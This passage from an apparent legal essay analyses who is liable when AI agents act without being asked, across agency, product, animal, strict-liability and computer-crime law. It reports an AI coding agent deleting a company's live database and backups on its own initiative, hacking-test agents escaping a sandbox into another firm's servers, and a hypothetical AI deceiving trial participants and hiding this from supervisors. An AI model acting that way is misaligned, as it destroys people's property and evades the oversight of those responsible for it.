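Suppose courts accept the café robot as an agent and apply the ordinary rules for employees. If the robot washes the café floor too early, the owner is liable. If it goes into the barber's and washes that floor, the owner can argue that it went on a frolic. That argument is stronger if the robot breaks into a hardware shop for detergent. Under these rules, an owner is less likely to be liable the further the system strays from what anyone asked it to do.

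When a human employee goes on a frolic, liability moves to the employee, so the victims still have someone to sue. Skelton went to prison, and the people whose data he leaked could sue him, though he probably couldn't have paid them all. A robot can't be sued, so applying the frolic rule to it leaves the victims with no claim.

Kolt quotes Oliver on a related problem with control. A principal is less likely to be liable for an agent that it controls less, so companies "could avoid liability by failing to control the AI programs they operate". A company that supervised its agents closely would therefore face more liability than a competitor that left its own agents unsupervised.

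One way to remove the paradox is to drop the limit on scope. *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a forum post, proposes that anyone who deploys an AI model should be liable for whatever it does, as if they had done it themselves. OpenAI would then count as having hacked Hugging Face. For wrongs that require intent, the test would be whether the AI had it. The proposal fits the point that software has no private life. But if "anyone deploying" includes Andrew, it puts unlimited liability on people who can't inspect or change the software, so the rule makes more sense for companies that run agents as a business.

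Courts could instead use Friendly's test and ask whether the harm was a characteristic risk of the activity. Wandering next door and leaving a wet floor is a characteristic risk of a washing robot that can move. The July breach was a characteristic risk of letting agents practise break-ins. If the café's robot cancelled a neighbour's electricity contract, the owner could still argue that this had nothing to do with washing floors. The test does not eliminate the paradox, but it extends liability a long way, and extends it further each time another type of agent goes astray in a new way.

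Another approach, proposed by O'Keefe and colleagues, is to give AI agents legal duties, so that an agent can commit a wrong for which the employer is responsible. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* compares this with a "fictive" version, in which a court asks only whether a human who did the same things would have broken the law. It likens the fictive version to calling a king's acts unlawful even if nobody can prosecute him. It favours actual duties, mainly because AI agents may think and act so differently from people that the comparison with a human would sometimes be difficult. Either version overcomes the UKJT's objection that software commits no wrong, but a legislature that adopted one would still need a rule about frolics, because neither version settles how far the employer's responsibility extends.

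Negligent supervision offers a partial answer under existing law. The Restatement makes a principal liable for carelessly selecting, training or supervising an agent, and Kolt thinks a similar rule could apply to the companies that design, deploy and supervise AI agents. If an AI agent strayed far from its task for a long time, that would count against the company as evidence that nobody was supervising it. But the claimant must again prove carelessness and foreseeable harm, and Kolt doubts whether the foreseeability requirement suits such unpredictable systems.

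For companies that run AI agents commercially, the case for dropping the frolic exception seems stronger than the case for keeping it. The exception protects employers from liability for what employees do for their own personal purposes. AI agents have no private lives, so it would mostly protect companies that lose control of their agents. The difficulty is as much political as legal, because a court that dropped the exception would make companies liable without fault for a very large class of new products, and many judges would prefer to leave that decision to a legislature.

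### Unrequested purchases

An AI agent can also cause trouble by making agreements nobody asked for, as in the Davos sponsorship that Yao discusses. Whether a human agent's deal binds the principal depends mostly on authority.

Suppose the café owner sets up an ordering agent and tells it to buy coffee beans from the usual supplier, for up to $300 at a time. The supplier offers cheaper beans to anyone who buys an espresso machine, and the agent orders one for $9,000. If the agent were a person, a court could find the owner bound in three ways:

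- Actual authority covers what the owner told the agent to do and whatever is necessary or incidental to it. A $9,000 machine is neither.
- Apparent authority exists if the owner's own conduct gave the supplier good reason to think that the agent could make the purchase. If the owner opened an account for the agent and had paid for two other machines it ordered, the supplier has a decent argument. A message from the agent that it has permission is not enough by itself.
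- Ratification happens when the owner accepts the deal afterwards. An owner who knows what happened and uses the machine for a month has probably ratified the purchase, while one who sends it back at once has not.

If none of these applied, the supplier could usually sue a human agent for claiming authority they did not have. It cannot sue the software, so the loss from an unauthorised deal would fall on the supplier unless the owner was careless or had agreed by contract to accept the risk.

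Under the instrument rule, the owner may be worse off. An order that the owner's software places from the owner's account looks like the owner's order, much as if the owner had typed one zero too many. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, allows programs to form a contract even if no human knew of or reviewed their actions. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court enforced cryptocurrency trades that a faulty exchange had made at about 250 times the market price. The programs followed fixed rules, so the court asked what the programmer had known when writing them. That question would be much less useful for an AI agent whose behaviour no programmer wrote.

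The instrument rule protects the owner when a robot injures a customer but can bind the owner to the contract when software buys a machine. Companies may therefore prefer to call an AI agent a tool in one lawsuit and something more independent in another. The tribunal in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* did not let the airline choose between these descriptions.

Ayres and Balkin think that someone who uses an AI agent to make a contract should not be able to object that they did not know what it was doing. That seems right, but not knowing about a purchase is different from having forbidden it. A supplier that knew about the $300 limit would have little reason to complain if a court refused to enforce the sale. The UKJT's work does not help much here because its draft Legal Statement left out contract formation, as CMS's *UKJT consultation* notes.

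### The PocketOS deletion

On April 24, 2026, Cursor, a commercial AI coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the main database of PocketOS, a company whose software car-rental businesses use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that the agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate area for testing changes. It used an access token (a digital key) that worked far beyond that area, and erased the live database and its backups in nine seconds with a single command to the hosting company Railway.

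PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote that the agent ran into an obstacle and tried to "fix" it by deleting a storage volume "entirely on its own initiative" (reproduced in the AI Incident Database). In his account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, he wrote that some customers had subscribed for five years and could not run their businesses without the software. According to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026), Railway had recovered the data by April 27.

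The deletion was rogue conduct because nobody asked for it and the assigned work was confined to the staging environment. But the agent was trying to get past an obstacle to its task, so an employee who did the same would have been acting in the course of employment, not on a frolic. If a careless programmer at PocketOS had deleted the database this way, PocketOS could have been vicariously liable to its customers, subject to its contracts with them and courts' usual reluctance to compensate financial losses. If a programmer had deleted it for revenge, the case would be closer to Skelton's.

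Because the agent was software, a customer relying on negligence would instead have to identify what PocketOS's people did wrong. An obvious candidate is leaving a powerful token where the agent could use it. But Crane might not have known how much the token could do, and a court would ask whether a careful company of that size would have checked.

The comparison with an employee doesn't fit PocketOS well, because PocketOS was both the user and the victim. If PocketOS was the agent's employer, it can't recover from itself, and the agent has no money. If Cursor's maker or Anthropic was the employer, PocketOS looks like a third party with a vicarious liability claim. *Mersey Docks* gives some support to the second view, because PocketOS chose the task but had limited influence over how the agent dealt with obstacles. But PocketOS did control what the agent could access, so a court might divide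 the loss. The software contracts would probably matter more than any rule about employers, because such contracts usually limit what a customer can claim.

Railway would have had a good argument from apparent authority. It received a valid command with a token from its customer's account, and it had no obvious way to know that PocketOS didn't want its data deleted. The scholar Tamar Frankel, whom Kolt quotes, observed that people are able to use delegated power for more purposes than they are permitted to. The token let the agent delete everything, and Railway could see that ability but not the purposes PocketOS had permitted.

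That would not answer a separate claim that Railway designed its system carelessly. The system carried out such commands immediately and irreversibly, although Railway already delayed some other deletions. After the incident, Railway extended the delay to these commands, so the same command would no longer destroy the data at once. Friendly had noted in 1968 that most modern dry docks had automatic locks on their valves.

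## Liability without fault

Vicarious liability lets a victim recover from an employer that did nothing wrong, but someone, usually an employee, must still have committed a wrong. Under a few other rules, the maker of a defective product, the keeper of a dangerous animal and, in some cases, anyone who carries on an exceptionally dangerous activity may have to pay for an injury even if everyone involved was careful.

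Courts apply these rules only to particular kinds of thing and particular kinds of loss, and an AI agent that breaks into a company's servers doesn't fit easily into any of these categories. In other respects the rules look well suited to rogue conduct, because most of them deal with things that do harm without orders. For example, the owner of a tiger that bites someone can't defend a claim by showing that nobody ordered the attack.

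### Defective products in the United States

In *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co.* (1944), a bottle exploded in a waitress's hand. She won her negligence claim, but Justice Roger Traynor of the Supreme Court of California thought she shouldn't have needed to prove carelessness, partly because an injured person can hardly know how the manufacturer made the bottle. His court adopted strict liability for defective products in 1963, and most other states followed. Traynor's reasoning applies at least as well to people hurt by AI, who usually know even less about how a developer trained its model.

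The claimant still has to prove a defect. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its own design, like the one kettle in ten thousand that leaves the factory with a loose wire. The manufacturer is then liable however good its inspections were. A design defect affects every kettle, and US courts use two main tests for it:

- Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect.
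- Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have prevented enough harm to justify its cost.

Suppose the maker of the café's floor-washing robot sold 10,000 of them. A $20 sensor in each would have stopped the robots from starting while people were in the room. The sensors would have cost $200,000 and prevented 30 falls with an average loss of $15,000, or $450,000 altogether, so the design without them fails the risk-utility test. This test is very close to Learned Hand's comparison, which makes strict liability for bad designs less strict than its name suggests. The main difference is that the court judges the robot rather than the engineers, so showing how carefully they worked is no defence.

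The risk-utility test works well for AI agents when the missing safeguard is simple. The agent that erased PocketOS's database could have asked a human to confirm the deletion, at almost no cost. The test works badly when the flaw is a general tendency to cheat on difficult tasks, because the claimant would need to identify a better way to train the model, which perhaps nobody knows. That claimant would prefer the consumer-expectations test, since customers don't expect a coding assistant to wipe their records, but California's courts reserve that test for accidents that jurors can judge from ordinary experience.

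A claimant might instead argue that rogue conduct is a manufacturing defect. Rogue conduct by definition crosses a limit, and if the developer set that limit, the system has departed from what the developer intended. The claimant then wouldn't need to propose a better design. But every copy of the model has the same tendency, so a court would probably treat the tendency as a design defect.

Under any of these tests, the claimant has a stronger case because nobody requested the deletion. If a user had ordered it, the developer could blame that user.

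It is less clear that AI software is a product. Ramakrishnan reports that no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service, and if it is a service, the claimant would have to rely on ordinary negligence. Contractual disclaimers have also protected software companies. Hyperdimensional's *How should AI liability work* explains that manufacturers of physical goods once used similar disclaimers, and that courts threw those out during the shift to strict liability but let software companies' disclaimers stand.

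In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued over the suicide of her son, who had used a companion chatbot. A federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to go ahead, treating the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeal court reviewed the ruling. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 bill, would create a federal claim against developers based on product liability principles.

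Product liability would not have helped Hugging Face much, even if software counted as a product. As Ramakrishnan points out, it doesn't cover a model that its developer uses internally and never sells or distributes. Courts also generally limit it to injuries and damage to property other than the product itself, so the cost of investigating a break-in would again be hard to recover.

### Why English law mostly excludes software

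The Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers strictly liable for defective products in Great Britain. A product is defective if its safety is not what people generally are entitled to expect. According to Marks & Clerk's *Law Commission Consulting On Changes To Product Liability Law* (2026), Parliament passed the Act after the thalidomide scandal, partly because manufacturers can usually spread losses through insurance or prices more easily than consumers can.

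The Act defines a product as "any goods or electricity", and its examples of goods include crops, ships and vehicles. English judges have usually treated goods as physical things. In *St Albans v ICL* (1996), a case about a faulty program for calculating local taxes, one judge said that a disk carrying a program was goods but the program itself was not. According to A&O Shearman, the UKJT therefore thinks the Act generally applies to AI only when the AI is part of a physical product.

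This makes the result depend on how the software is supplied. The customer who broke a wrist slipping on the café's wet floor could sue the robot's manufacturer under the Act, because a robot is clearly goods. Maya, who broke hers after receiving the wrong tablets because of the pharmacy's AI system, probably could not sue that system's developer under the Act if it supplied the software online.

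The Law Commission, which recommends changes to the law of England and Wales, proposes removing this distinction by treating AI systems as products however a company supplies them. Its consultation on the proposal runs from October 8, 2026 to January 14, 2027. The Commission expects to publish its final report in late 2027, according to its *Product liability* page, and the government would then have to decide whether to legislate.

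One of its proposals could matter a great deal when nobody can explain why a model acted as it did. Mondaq's *Will Great Britain Follow The EU With Reform Of Product Liability Law?* describes a choice for defendants in exceptionally difficult cases. The developer could accept the alleged defect, with damages starting at 50%, or take on the burden of proving there was none. If Maya's injury were worth £40,000, the developer could accept damages starting at £20,000 or risk being liable for the full amount.

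### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) treats software, including cloud-based software, as a product and AI developers as manufacturers. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026, and member states have until that date to write it into national law.

Not all EU member states are ready for the new Product Liability Directive. Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Germany has taken significant steps while Spain is at an early stage. Ireland had published no draft law by December 4, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). The old rules will continue to apply to older products for about ten years.

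Recital 32 comes closer to addressing rogue conduct than anything in American or English product liability law. It concerns products that can learn or acquire new features, and it states that a manufacturer whose product has "the ability to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm". The basis is the public's legitimate expectation that software will be designed to prevent hazardous behaviour.

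But a recital only helps courts interpret the Directive's articles, which still require the claimant to prove a defect. A product is defective if it is less safe than the public at large is entitled to expect. A court can't treat an act as a defect just because it was unexpected, though an unexpected act that injures someone will often be good evidence of a defect.

The Directive makes it easier for claimants to prove their case. Courts must presume a defect if the claimant shows that an "obvious malfunction" caused the damage in ordinary use. They must also presume a defect, a causal link or both where the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the missing element is likely. The claimant doesn't have to explain an AI system's inner workings. The developer can rebut these presumptions, but it can't avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect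 in a warning.

Developers still have one defence that could matter for rogue conduct. A manufacturer is not liable if the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect while the product was under its control. Whether this defence succeeds depends largely on how the court describes the defect. Nobody could have discovered in advance that a particular agent would delete a particular folder, but developers have known for years that agents sometimes break rules to finish a task. If the court treats that tendency as the defect, the defence should fail. It would be more likely to succeed for a kind of behaviour that no researcher had seen before.

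The Directive's biggest limits are on who can claim and for which losses. Only natural persons, meaning humans, can claim. They can recover for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property they don't use exclusively for work, and the loss or corruption of data they don't use for work at all. The table applies these rules to several cases, assuming that EU law governs them and the product came onto the market after December 9, 2026.

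| What happens | Would the Directive cover the loss? |
|---|---|
| The café robot washes the floor at lunchtime and a customer breaks a wrist | Yes, if the robot is defective |
| A pharmacy's AI system sends Maya the wrong tablets and she is injured | Yes, if the system is defective |
| An AI assistant tidies a computer and permanently deletes a family's photos | Yes, if the assistant is defective |
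| Cursor's agent deletes PocketOS's database | No, because PocketOS is a company and used the data for business |
| Andrew's agent bumps someone from a gym class | No, because nobody suffers an injury or loses property or data |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | No |

Hugging Face's claim would fail because Hugging Face is a company, its servers and code are business property, and the Directive excludes data leaks. An individual whose private details leaked in such a breach would have to rely on data protection law. OpenAI could also argue that it never placed the research model on the market.

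That last argument could fail, because the Directive also covers products that a company puts into service without selling them, and its definition of a manufacturer includes a company that makes a product for its own use. If a developer in Paris tested an unreleased agent and it wiped a stranger's family photos, the stranger could argue that the test was the product's first commercial use. The developer would answer that a test isn't use. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, reports that recent incidents have intensified the European debate about who is responsible for harm during testing, so legislators may settle the question before a court does.

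### Dangerous animals

Animals are an appealing model for AI agents because they act by themselves and the law has never treated them as persons. England's Animals Act 1971 divides animals into two groups. The keeper of an animal from a dangerous species, such as a tiger, is strictly liable for the damage it does, with a few defences. The individual animal's character is irrelevant. In *Behrens v. Bertram Mills Circus* (1957), decided under the older common law, a well-trained elephant took fright at a small dog and injured two people in a booth. The circus was liable, although the judge accepted that the elephant was no more dangerous than a cow.

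For other species, such as dogs and horses, the victim has to prove three things:

- The animal was likely to cause this kind of damage unless restrained, or any such damage was likely to be severe.
- The reason was a characteristic that is unusual in the species, or that appears only at particular times or in particular circumstances.
- The keeper knew about the characteristic.

In *Mirvahedy v. Henley* (2003), something frightened three horses in a field in Devon. They broke out, and one collided with a car on a main road. The owners had not been careless, but the House of Lords held them liable by three votes to two. They were liable because they knew that horses, which don't normally bolt through fences, do so when terrified.

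AI agents that cheat on difficult tasks behave a little like those horses. They usually follow instructions, but some ignore limits under pressure. Under a similar rule, OpenAI could be liable for the July breach even if its sandbox had been as good as anyone could make it, provided the company knew about this tendency.

Under the knowledge requirement, what an employee learned while in charge of the animal counts as the keeper's knowledge, whether or not the employee told anyone. By this rule, what an OpenAI team saw in late May might count as the company's knowledge, even though the leaders handling the July 5 incident did not appreciate its significance.

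But the keeper must actually have known of the dangerous tendency, whereas in negligence it is enough that a reasonable person would have known. A developer that avoids testing for dangerous tendencies would be less exposed to liability under this rule than under negligence, which is a bad incentive for companies that train AI agents. A legislature could extend the rule to what the keeper ought to have known, but courts would then have to decide what a reasonable developer would have discovered, as they do in negligence.

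The rule for dangerous species avoids this problem, since it doesn't depend on what the keeper knew. But applying it to AI would require a list of dangerous systems, and an AI system's danger, unlike a tiger's, depends heavily on how someone sets it up. OpenAI found that the ChatGPT setup can make its model more than a hundred times less prone to compromise infrastructure. Each entry on a sensible list would therefore have to specify the model, its access and its safeguards.

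It is also unclear who an AI agent's keeper is. Under the 1971 Act, an animal's keeper is usually whoever owns or possesses it. Andrew did not own or possess the model behind his gym-booking agent, which probably ran on a company's computers, so the developer or deployer is the better candidate.

No court could apply the Act to software, so it serves here as a model for legislation. US law similarly distinguishes wild animals from domestic ones with known dangerous tendencies, although many states have dropped the knowledge requirement for dog bites. In both countries, an owner can be liable even if nobody told the dog to bite. If the owner had ordered the attack, the victim would have a simpler claim for an intentional wrong.

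### Escapes and abnormally dangerous activities

In the 1860s, the Lancashire mill owner John Rylands hired contractors to build a reservoir. They found old mine shafts under the site but didn't seal them properly, and the water burst through and flooded Thomas Fletcher's mine. Rylands himself had not been careless, but in *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868) the House of Lords held him liable, approving the principle that someone who brings a dangerous thing onto their land for their own purposes must keep it there at their peril.

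English courts have narrowed the rule in *Rylands v. Fletcher* in ways that exclude most AI harm. It now protects only interests in land, so it doesn't cover personal injuries or a company's lost data. The defendant's use of the land must be extraordinary, the kind of damage must be foreseeable, and something dangerous must leave the land. In *Read v. Lyons* (1947), an inspector injured by a shell that exploded inside a munitions factory lost her case because nothing had escaped. An AI agent that gets out of a sandbox can attack another company while the model itself keeps running on its developer's computers, and a court might decide that only messages had left the developer's land.

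US courts have broadened the idea into a rule about activities. Under the Restatement, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common use. Blasting with dynamite is the standard example. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* compares frontier AI development to blasting and to keeping a tiger. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* suggests that courts could treat training and deploying systems with "unpredictable and uncontrollable properties" as abnormally dangerous.

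Whether that is right depends largely on how much reasonable care can achieve. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a toxic chemical leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago. Judge Richard Posner refused to hold the shipper strictly liable. He reasoned that proper maintenance of tank cars prevents such leaks, so negligence law could deal with the problem. A developer could make the same argument about the July breach, since better monitoring might well have stopped it. But Weil and Toner both think nobody yet knows how to make highly capable agents reliably safe. If they are right, blasting is a better comparison than the tank car.

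The other conditions are also difficult. The activity must be uncommon, and more than a billion people use AI. A court would therefore have to define the activity narrowly, for example as training frontier models or testing hacking agents with reduced safeguards, which only a few companies do. The risk must also be one of physical harm, which fits an AI system that helps run a power grid much better than one that reads another company's code. Where the rule does apply, a defendant is liable even if nobody requested the harm, just as someone who blasts rock is liable when a stone flies the wrong way.

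### Weil's proposal for punitive damages

*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) supports strict liability because developers create risks that mostly fall on other people. If developers had to pay for all the harm they caused, they would have a reason to weigh it. But nobody could collect damages for the worst harms. A developer that caused a $1 trillion catastrophe would go bankrupt long before it had paid for the harm, and the courts might not be functioning.

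Weil's answer is to charge developers for those risks earlier, when a system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse. The extra money would take the form of punitive damages. His example is an AI system that runs a trial of a risky drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces them and hides this from its supervisors. The numbers work as follows:

- The drug injures 100 participants, who each suffer $100,000 of harm, so ordinary compensation comes to $10 million.
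- The jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% risk of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is 0.2% × $1 trillion = $2 billion.
- Each participant receives a one-hundredth share of the $2 billion, or $20 million, on top of the $100,000.

Here it matters a great deal that no one requested the conduct, because this shows the jury that the system was not doing what its deployers wanted and so might have done something far worse. A malfunction that injured the same 100 people might reveal no such risk.

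The proposal would require major changes to US law. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness. The US Supreme Court also said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would satisfy the Constitution. In Weil's example, the punitive damages are 200 times the compensation. A state legislature could remove the need for malice but not the constitutional limit. Weil replies that some precedents allow high multiples.

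The jury would also have to estimate the probability of something that didn't happen. Weil accepts that this is hard but argues that a regulator has to make the same estimate with less information, because a jury has at least seen how the system failed. This is a fair reply, though seeing one failure may not help a jury much in choosing between 0.2% and 0.002%, a difference that would change the award by a factor of 100.

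Moreover, $2 billion is enough only if every such deployment ends in a lawsuit. If one in ten does, a developer can expect to pay $200 million for a risk worth $2 billion. The court would have to award $20 billion to make up the difference, which many developers couldn't pay either. Weil acknowledges a version of this problem, writing that the scheme works poorly if smaller incidents are unlikely to come before the catastrophe. The July breach looks like the sort of warning Weil has in mind, but Hugging Face asked for computing power and never sued, so no jury could have awarded anything.

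### Objections to strict liability

The most common objection to strict liability is that it would discourage innovation. Ramakrishnan, for example, argues that it would suppress useful services. Weil would support beneficial work through grants, tax credits and prizes rather than let developers leave the costs of their accidents with victims. European politicians are having a similar argument about whether to revive the EU's withdrawn AI liability rules. "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative," one Green member of the European Parliament said, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

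The objection that strict liability hinders innovation is strongest for harm that comes from giving people what they ask for, since a developer can often reduce that harm only by refusing more requests. Preventing rogue conduct usually doesn't require this tradeoff. An agent that doesn't break into other companies' computers is no less useful to honest customers, although one that stops to ask permission will be slower. The case for strict liability is therefore stronger for unrequested acts than for everything an AI system does.

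Another objection is that strict liability duplicates incentives that developers already have, since they face negligence claims, regulators and customers who can leave. In simple models, a developer takes the same precautions under strict liability as under negligence, because under both rules it pays for any precaution that costs less than the harm prevented.

Weil replies that negligence requires only established precautions and gives developers no reason to invent new ones. Suppose the security firm from the earlier example takes both worthwhile precautions, and each test still carries an expected loss of $10,000. If the firm runs 500 tests a year, strict liability costs it an average of $5 million a year, so it would spend $1 million on research that halved the remaining risk. Under negligence it pays nothing for those accidents, so the research would save it nothing. The firm also can't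 count on customers to reward it for fewer accidents, because the companies its agents break into aren't its customers.

Developers also argue that they are too remote from the use of their models, and that the business that chose the task should pay. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights disagrees. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), it argues that powerful developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability to deployers, who are often in a worse position to identify risks, and that responsibility should sit with those best able to prevent harm.

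Remoteness, like the comparison to a knife maker, is a better argument for a company that publishes its model than for one that runs it on its own computers. It is a weaker defence against claims over rogue conduct than over misuse, because a tendency to ignore limits probably comes from training, which the developer controls.

A separate objection, made by Frazier, is that differing state liability rules would put small developers at a disadvantage. Weil replied to this claim in 2025. The EU's Directive offers a partial solution by letting a manufacturer agree not to seek to recover damages from a small company whose software it uses. The injured person can still sue either company.

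### Compulsory insurance

Strict liability helps victims only if the defendant can pay, so proposals for it often include compulsory insurance. Britain has a modest precedent in its rule that anyone who keeps a tiger at home must have a licence and insurance against the damage it might do. For larger risks, the usual model is the US Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which Congress passed because insurers wouldn't cover the full cost of a nuclear accident and companies wouldn't build reactors without cover.

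Under the Act, each reactor's operator buys a private policy. If an accident costs more than the policy covers, all the operators pay into a common pool. In 2024 the two layers together came to about $16 billion. The Act caps the industry's liability at that total, and Congress would have to decide what to do about any further losses. In a serious accident, operators also give up the defence that they took reasonable care.

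Matthew van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung suggested that the Act might be a good model for AI. Weil disagrees because it caps liability. He argues that regulators know how to make nuclear plants safe, so it may be tolerable for the public to carry the small risk that remains. Nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI systems safe, and a cap would relieve developers of the risk they most need to consider. A cap makes sense only if liability is meant to compensate victims and not to prevent catastrophes.

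The small number of AI companies is also a problem. In the United States, the cost of a nuclear accident can be spread across more than 90 reactors, but there are only a handful of frontier AI developers. If five of them had to provide $16 billion, each would owe $3.2 billion, possibly for an accident another company caused. This would at least give them a strong reason to watch each other's safety practices.

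Weil would instead require insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, without a cap. A developer that couldn't persuade an insurer to cover it, or investors to put up enough capital, couldn't deploy the model. The insurer would provide a cautious second opinion on the model's risk. But this insurance may not be available. Anthropic told investors in November that an AI catastrophe could be too large for the entire insurance industry. If nobody could meet the requirement, it would be a ban. Some people would welcome a ban, but a legislature should probably choose one openly.

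The requirement would also have to begin before deployment, since the July agents escaped during a test, and specify that policies cover unrequested acts. Liability insurance commonly excludes harm that the policyholder intended. That exclusion shouldn't apply to rogue conduct, because nobody at the company intended it. But an insurer could also exclude autonomous acts by software, which would leave the victim's harm uncovered. According to Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework*, Italy has let people harmed by AI sue the liability insurer directly since September 30, but that right helps only if the policy covers the harm.

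## Crimes and wrongs that require intent

Criminal law usually requires more than carelessness, unlike strict liability, which applies even to someone who was careful. A prosecutor has to prove that a particular person or company committed the forbidden act with a guilty state of mind, or *mens rea*. This is the hardest thing to prove when an AI agent breaks into a computer that no human told it to attack.

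### Mens rea

In *Morissette v. United States* (1952), a man hunting deer on an Air Force bombing range in Michigan took rusty bomb casings, flattened them and sold them for $84. The government charged him with stealing its property. Morissette said he thought the Air Force had abandoned the casings, but the trial judge treated this as irrelevant. The Supreme Court reversed his conviction because a person who takes something in the honest belief that nobody owns it does not commit theft.

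Lawyers distinguish several states of mind. Suppose a farmer burns the stubble in a field, and the fire destroys a neighbour's barn:

- The farmer acts with intent if the aim is to burn the barn.
- The farmer acts with knowledge if the barn is so close that it is practically certain to burn, even if the farmer would rather it didn't.
- The farmer is reckless if they see the wind blowing towards the barn, realise the danger, and light the fire anyway without a good reason.
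- The farmer is negligent if they never think about the wind, although a careful farmer would have.

Negligence is enough for a lawsuit, but it is enough for relatively few serious crimes. The line between negligence and recklessness therefore matters, and it depends on whether the person noticed the risk. In *R v G* (2003), two boys aged 11 and 12 set fire to newspapers behind a shop in England and left, expecting the fire to go out, but it caused about £1 million of damage. The House of Lords quashed their convictions because a person is not reckless about a risk they never noticed.

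The guilty state of mind must also concern the act charged. In July, people at OpenAI chose to run a hacking test, but as far as is known, nobody there chose to enter Hugging Face's systems. Courts usually infer intent from behaviour. The agents' behaviour looks deliberate, but it is poor evidence of what any human at OpenAI intended.

### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main US federal law against hacking. Its broadest offence, in the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure § 1030* (2015), applies to anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization" and thereby obtains information from a protected computer, which in practice means nearly any computer on the internet. The table applies this offence to the July breach.

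| Element | Could a prosecutor prove it against OpenAI? |
|---|---|
| A person ("whoever") | Yes, because the term includes companies |
| Accessed a computer | Probably, since OpenAI ran the agents and no outside customer was using them |
| Did so intentionally | Not on the known facts, since OpenAI learned of the attack only afterwards |
| Had no authorization | Yes, because Hugging Face gave none |
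| Obtained information | Yes, including four private code repositories |
| From a protected computer | Yes |

The prosecutor could prove almost everything except intent. A US company can be guilty of a crime that an employee commits at work, at least partly for the company's benefit, but normally an employee must have had the guilty state of mind. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an appeals court allowed a jury to combine what different employees knew. That might help a prosecutor combine the warnings that separate OpenAI teams saw in May, June and July. Together, the warnings would still show only knowledge of a risk, not an intention to enter Hugging Face.

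### The recklessness clause

The CFAA also has three offences that concern damage, one of which involves recklessness. Cohen and colleagues think this offence could apply to the July breach. They suggest a prosecutor could call it reckless to give a highly capable model the job of exploiting software flaws, deliberately turn off its safeguards, and leave it some connection to the outside world.

It is difficult to determine what the recklessness has to be about. The penalties below are the maximum prison terms for a first offence. The first two apply if the offence causes one of several listed harms, such as a loss of at least $5,000.

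| Clause | What the person must do intentionally or knowingly | State of mind about the damage | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a)(5)(A) | Send a program, code or command | Intent | 10 years |
| (a)(5)(B) | Access a protected computer without authorization | Recklessness | 5 years |
| (a)(5)(C) | Access a protected computer without authorization | None required | 1 year |

Suppose a student guesses a hospital's password out of curiosity, realises that exploring the system might crash the booking system, and carries on until it does. Clause (B) applies because the student intended the access and was reckless about the damage. If the student had no idea that anything might crash, clause (C) would still apply. Congress relaxed the state of mind required for the damage but still required intentional access. Recklessly running a dangerous test is therefore not enough unless someone also intended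 the access.

A prosecutor might point out that OpenAI intended its agents to break into computers, but it intended them to break into only the test's own targets, which it was entitled to attack. Criminal law sometimes transfers a guilty intention from one victim to another, as when a gunman aims at one person and kills someone else. But someone who fires at a paper target and hits a passer-by has no guilty intention to transfer, though they may have been very careless.

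Cohen and colleagues also cite *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), in which a court allowed a CFAA claim over a remote software update that accidentally damaged a car's system. The case doesn't fill the gap either, because the manufacturer meant to access the car.

The prosecutor's best remaining argument is that OpenAI's staff knew the agents would break into outside companies. If they had been practically certain of this, a court might treat running the test as intentional access. The earlier warnings probably don't prove such certainty, since they showed only that an attack on an outsider was much more likely. The case would be far stronger against a company whose staff watched its agents enter someone else's servers and let them continue.

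The CFAA also lets victims sue, and its definition of "loss" includes the reasonable cost of responding to an attack and restoring systems. This would have been a big advantage for Hugging Face, because courts are reluctant to compensate those costs in an ordinary negligence claim. But the victim has to prove a violation of the Act, including intent, and the Act expressly bars claims for the negligent design of software.

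### *United States v. Morris*

In November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself across the early internet. He wanted to show how poor the network's security was without disrupting anyone's work. The program therefore checked each computer for an existing copy. Morris worried that administrators would fake a positive result to keep the program out, so he made it copy itself anyway every seventh time it got that result. The copies ran this check far more often than he had expected, and computers at universities, military sites and medical research centres slowed down or crashed. Morris and a friend sent out anonymous instructions for stopping the program, but the network was too clogged to deliver them in time.

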